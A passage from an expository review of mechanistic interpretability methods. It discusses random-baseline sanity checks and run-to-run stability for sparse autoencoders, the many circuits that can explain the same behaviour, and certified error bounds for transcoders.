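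They add that dictionaries for trained models may well contain features that the models learned, even though the average score can't show this. Features from random models mostly responded to one word, such as "small". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. An earlier study of models that play chess also found much more meaningful features in trained models than in random ones.

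The comparison with a random transformer doesn't work for tests that run the model on the rebuilt activations and check its next-token predictions. A random transformer predicts text very badly with either its original or its rebuilt activations, so there is no good performance to preserve.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models intact and instead randomised parts of the dictionary. Some dictionaries could not change the directions their features wrote to, others could not change when their features became active, and a third kind had to stay close to its random starting directions. Their main scores were:

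| Measure | Fully trained dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third kind of dictionary can still learn a fair amount, because its features only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A feature could then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting direction. So a good score for this kind of dictionary is weaker evidence against the measures than a good score for one with fully fixed directions.

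In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, or 99.9% when all the features were equally common. The reconstruction score barely reflected the large difference in recovery between TopK and the other three.

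### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders, like the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained, learn partly different features in each training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights, then paired the most similar features across runs. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

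Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features still had accurate descriptions, so they weren't just noise. One dictionary might have a feature for animals where another has separate features for dogs and cats. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

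Some of the instability is avoidable. Longer training increased the overlap, and so did using an older design based on ReLU. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred, but they used that design and smaller dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is evidence against the idea that scale will make them converge.

### How many circuits pass the same test?

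In a very small network, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swapping intermediate values had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms met this test, with 159 different placements in total.

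The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. Language models learn many different tasks, so they could have less spare capacity than these toy networks suggest. Méloux and colleagues also found the problem outside logic, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

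An example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why a test on outputs can't choose between circuits. Suppose the bank's network has two units, A and B. Each switches on when an applicant has missed a payment, and the network refuses if either is on. A circuit with only A gives the right answer for everyone, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. An intervention does. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, the results are:

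| | Switch A on | Switch B on |
|---|---|---|
| Network | refuse | refuse |
| Circuit with A only | refuse | approve |
| Circuit with B only | approve | refuse |
| Circuit with A and B | refuse | refuse |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network. Adding questions can only shrink the set of surrogates that answer every question correctly. In a large model, the hard part is knowing which interventions to try.

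### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 in common, and both chose the right name on every prompt when all other edges carried zeros. They also found a circuit with three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of them.

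Chen and colleagues' scores don't establish their conclusion that GPT-2 contains many separate mechanisms for the task, all at work in normal operation. The scores measure success at the task instead of agreement with the model, and Drori showed with a nonsense task that pruning can find circuits that the model doesn't use. One of Chen and colleagues' own results also counts against the conclusion. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though it still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. Either the 96 edges that the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when everything outside it is switched off.

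Circuits can differ without being competing explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training text. The circuits differed, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found by varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis were not interchangeable. Comparing lists of edges can't show which case applies, so researchers have to run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

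The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models. Smaller or different groups that worked equally well were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

A stand-in model's fidelity score should be compared with the fidelity of separate networks to each other. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so any of them would have perfect fidelity to any other. But the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

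### What can researchers prove about a replacement model?

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limited guarantee. Despite the title, they don't prove that faithful explanations are impossible. They give an algorithm that can certify, for one layer at a time, that

|MLP(x) − T(x)| ≤ δ

for every output number and every input x in a given box, where T is a transcoder. A box sets a lowest and highest value for each activation. A similar guarantee covers sparse autoencoders.

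Suppose an MLP outputs its input x unchanged and a transcoder outputs 0.5x + 0.25. The two match at x = 0.5, so a test at that point would find no error. But across the range from x = 0 to x = 1, the gap reaches 0.25, so that is the smallest error bound δ that could be certified for the whole range.

The algorithm passes the whole box through both networks and rounds outwards wherever an exact calculation would be too slow. The bound it certifies is therefore never smaller than the real gap, but it may be much larger. Ladner and Althoff also search for inputs that produce a large gap, which gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just a result of the rounding.

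They built the boxes from the activations of paraphrased sentences. Paraphrasing alone changed the features a lot. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer, depending on the model and the type of surrogate. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.38. The surrogates don't account for all of this change, because a single synonym also changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time.

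Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder to improve the guarantee lowered the certified gap by about 90%. Still, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff propose certifying a whole model by chaining its layers, but their boxes are still too small for that, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

A certified δ guarantees layer-by-layer fidelity but not mechanistic faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims instead to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when researchers change some of the examples they used to find it. It contrasts this with work by Hadad and colleagues, which certifies that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* certifies a claim about a network only if the claim holds for every possibility consistent with the measurements, and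 otherwise makes no claim.

### Does a surrogate have to be the only correct one?

On the pragmatic view, a surrogate only has to answer the questions people use it for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. By this standard, the bank's credit-history rule is good enough for forecasting decisions about applicants like those in its records, but not for advising a refused applicant.

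*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this view, provided that researchers state which questions the surrogate is meant to answer and report its remaining error, its uncertainty and its score against a null baseline. A surrogate's apparent usefulness can be spurious if it would have seemed just as useful on a random network. If several surrogates answer the questions equally well, researchers should report all of them, or at least what they have in common. For the two-unit network, a test on outputs supports the claim that either unit is enough, but not the claim that unit A makes the decision.

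Someone who believes that a model runs one particular algorithm needs the same evidence, because finding that algorithm means ruling out the others.
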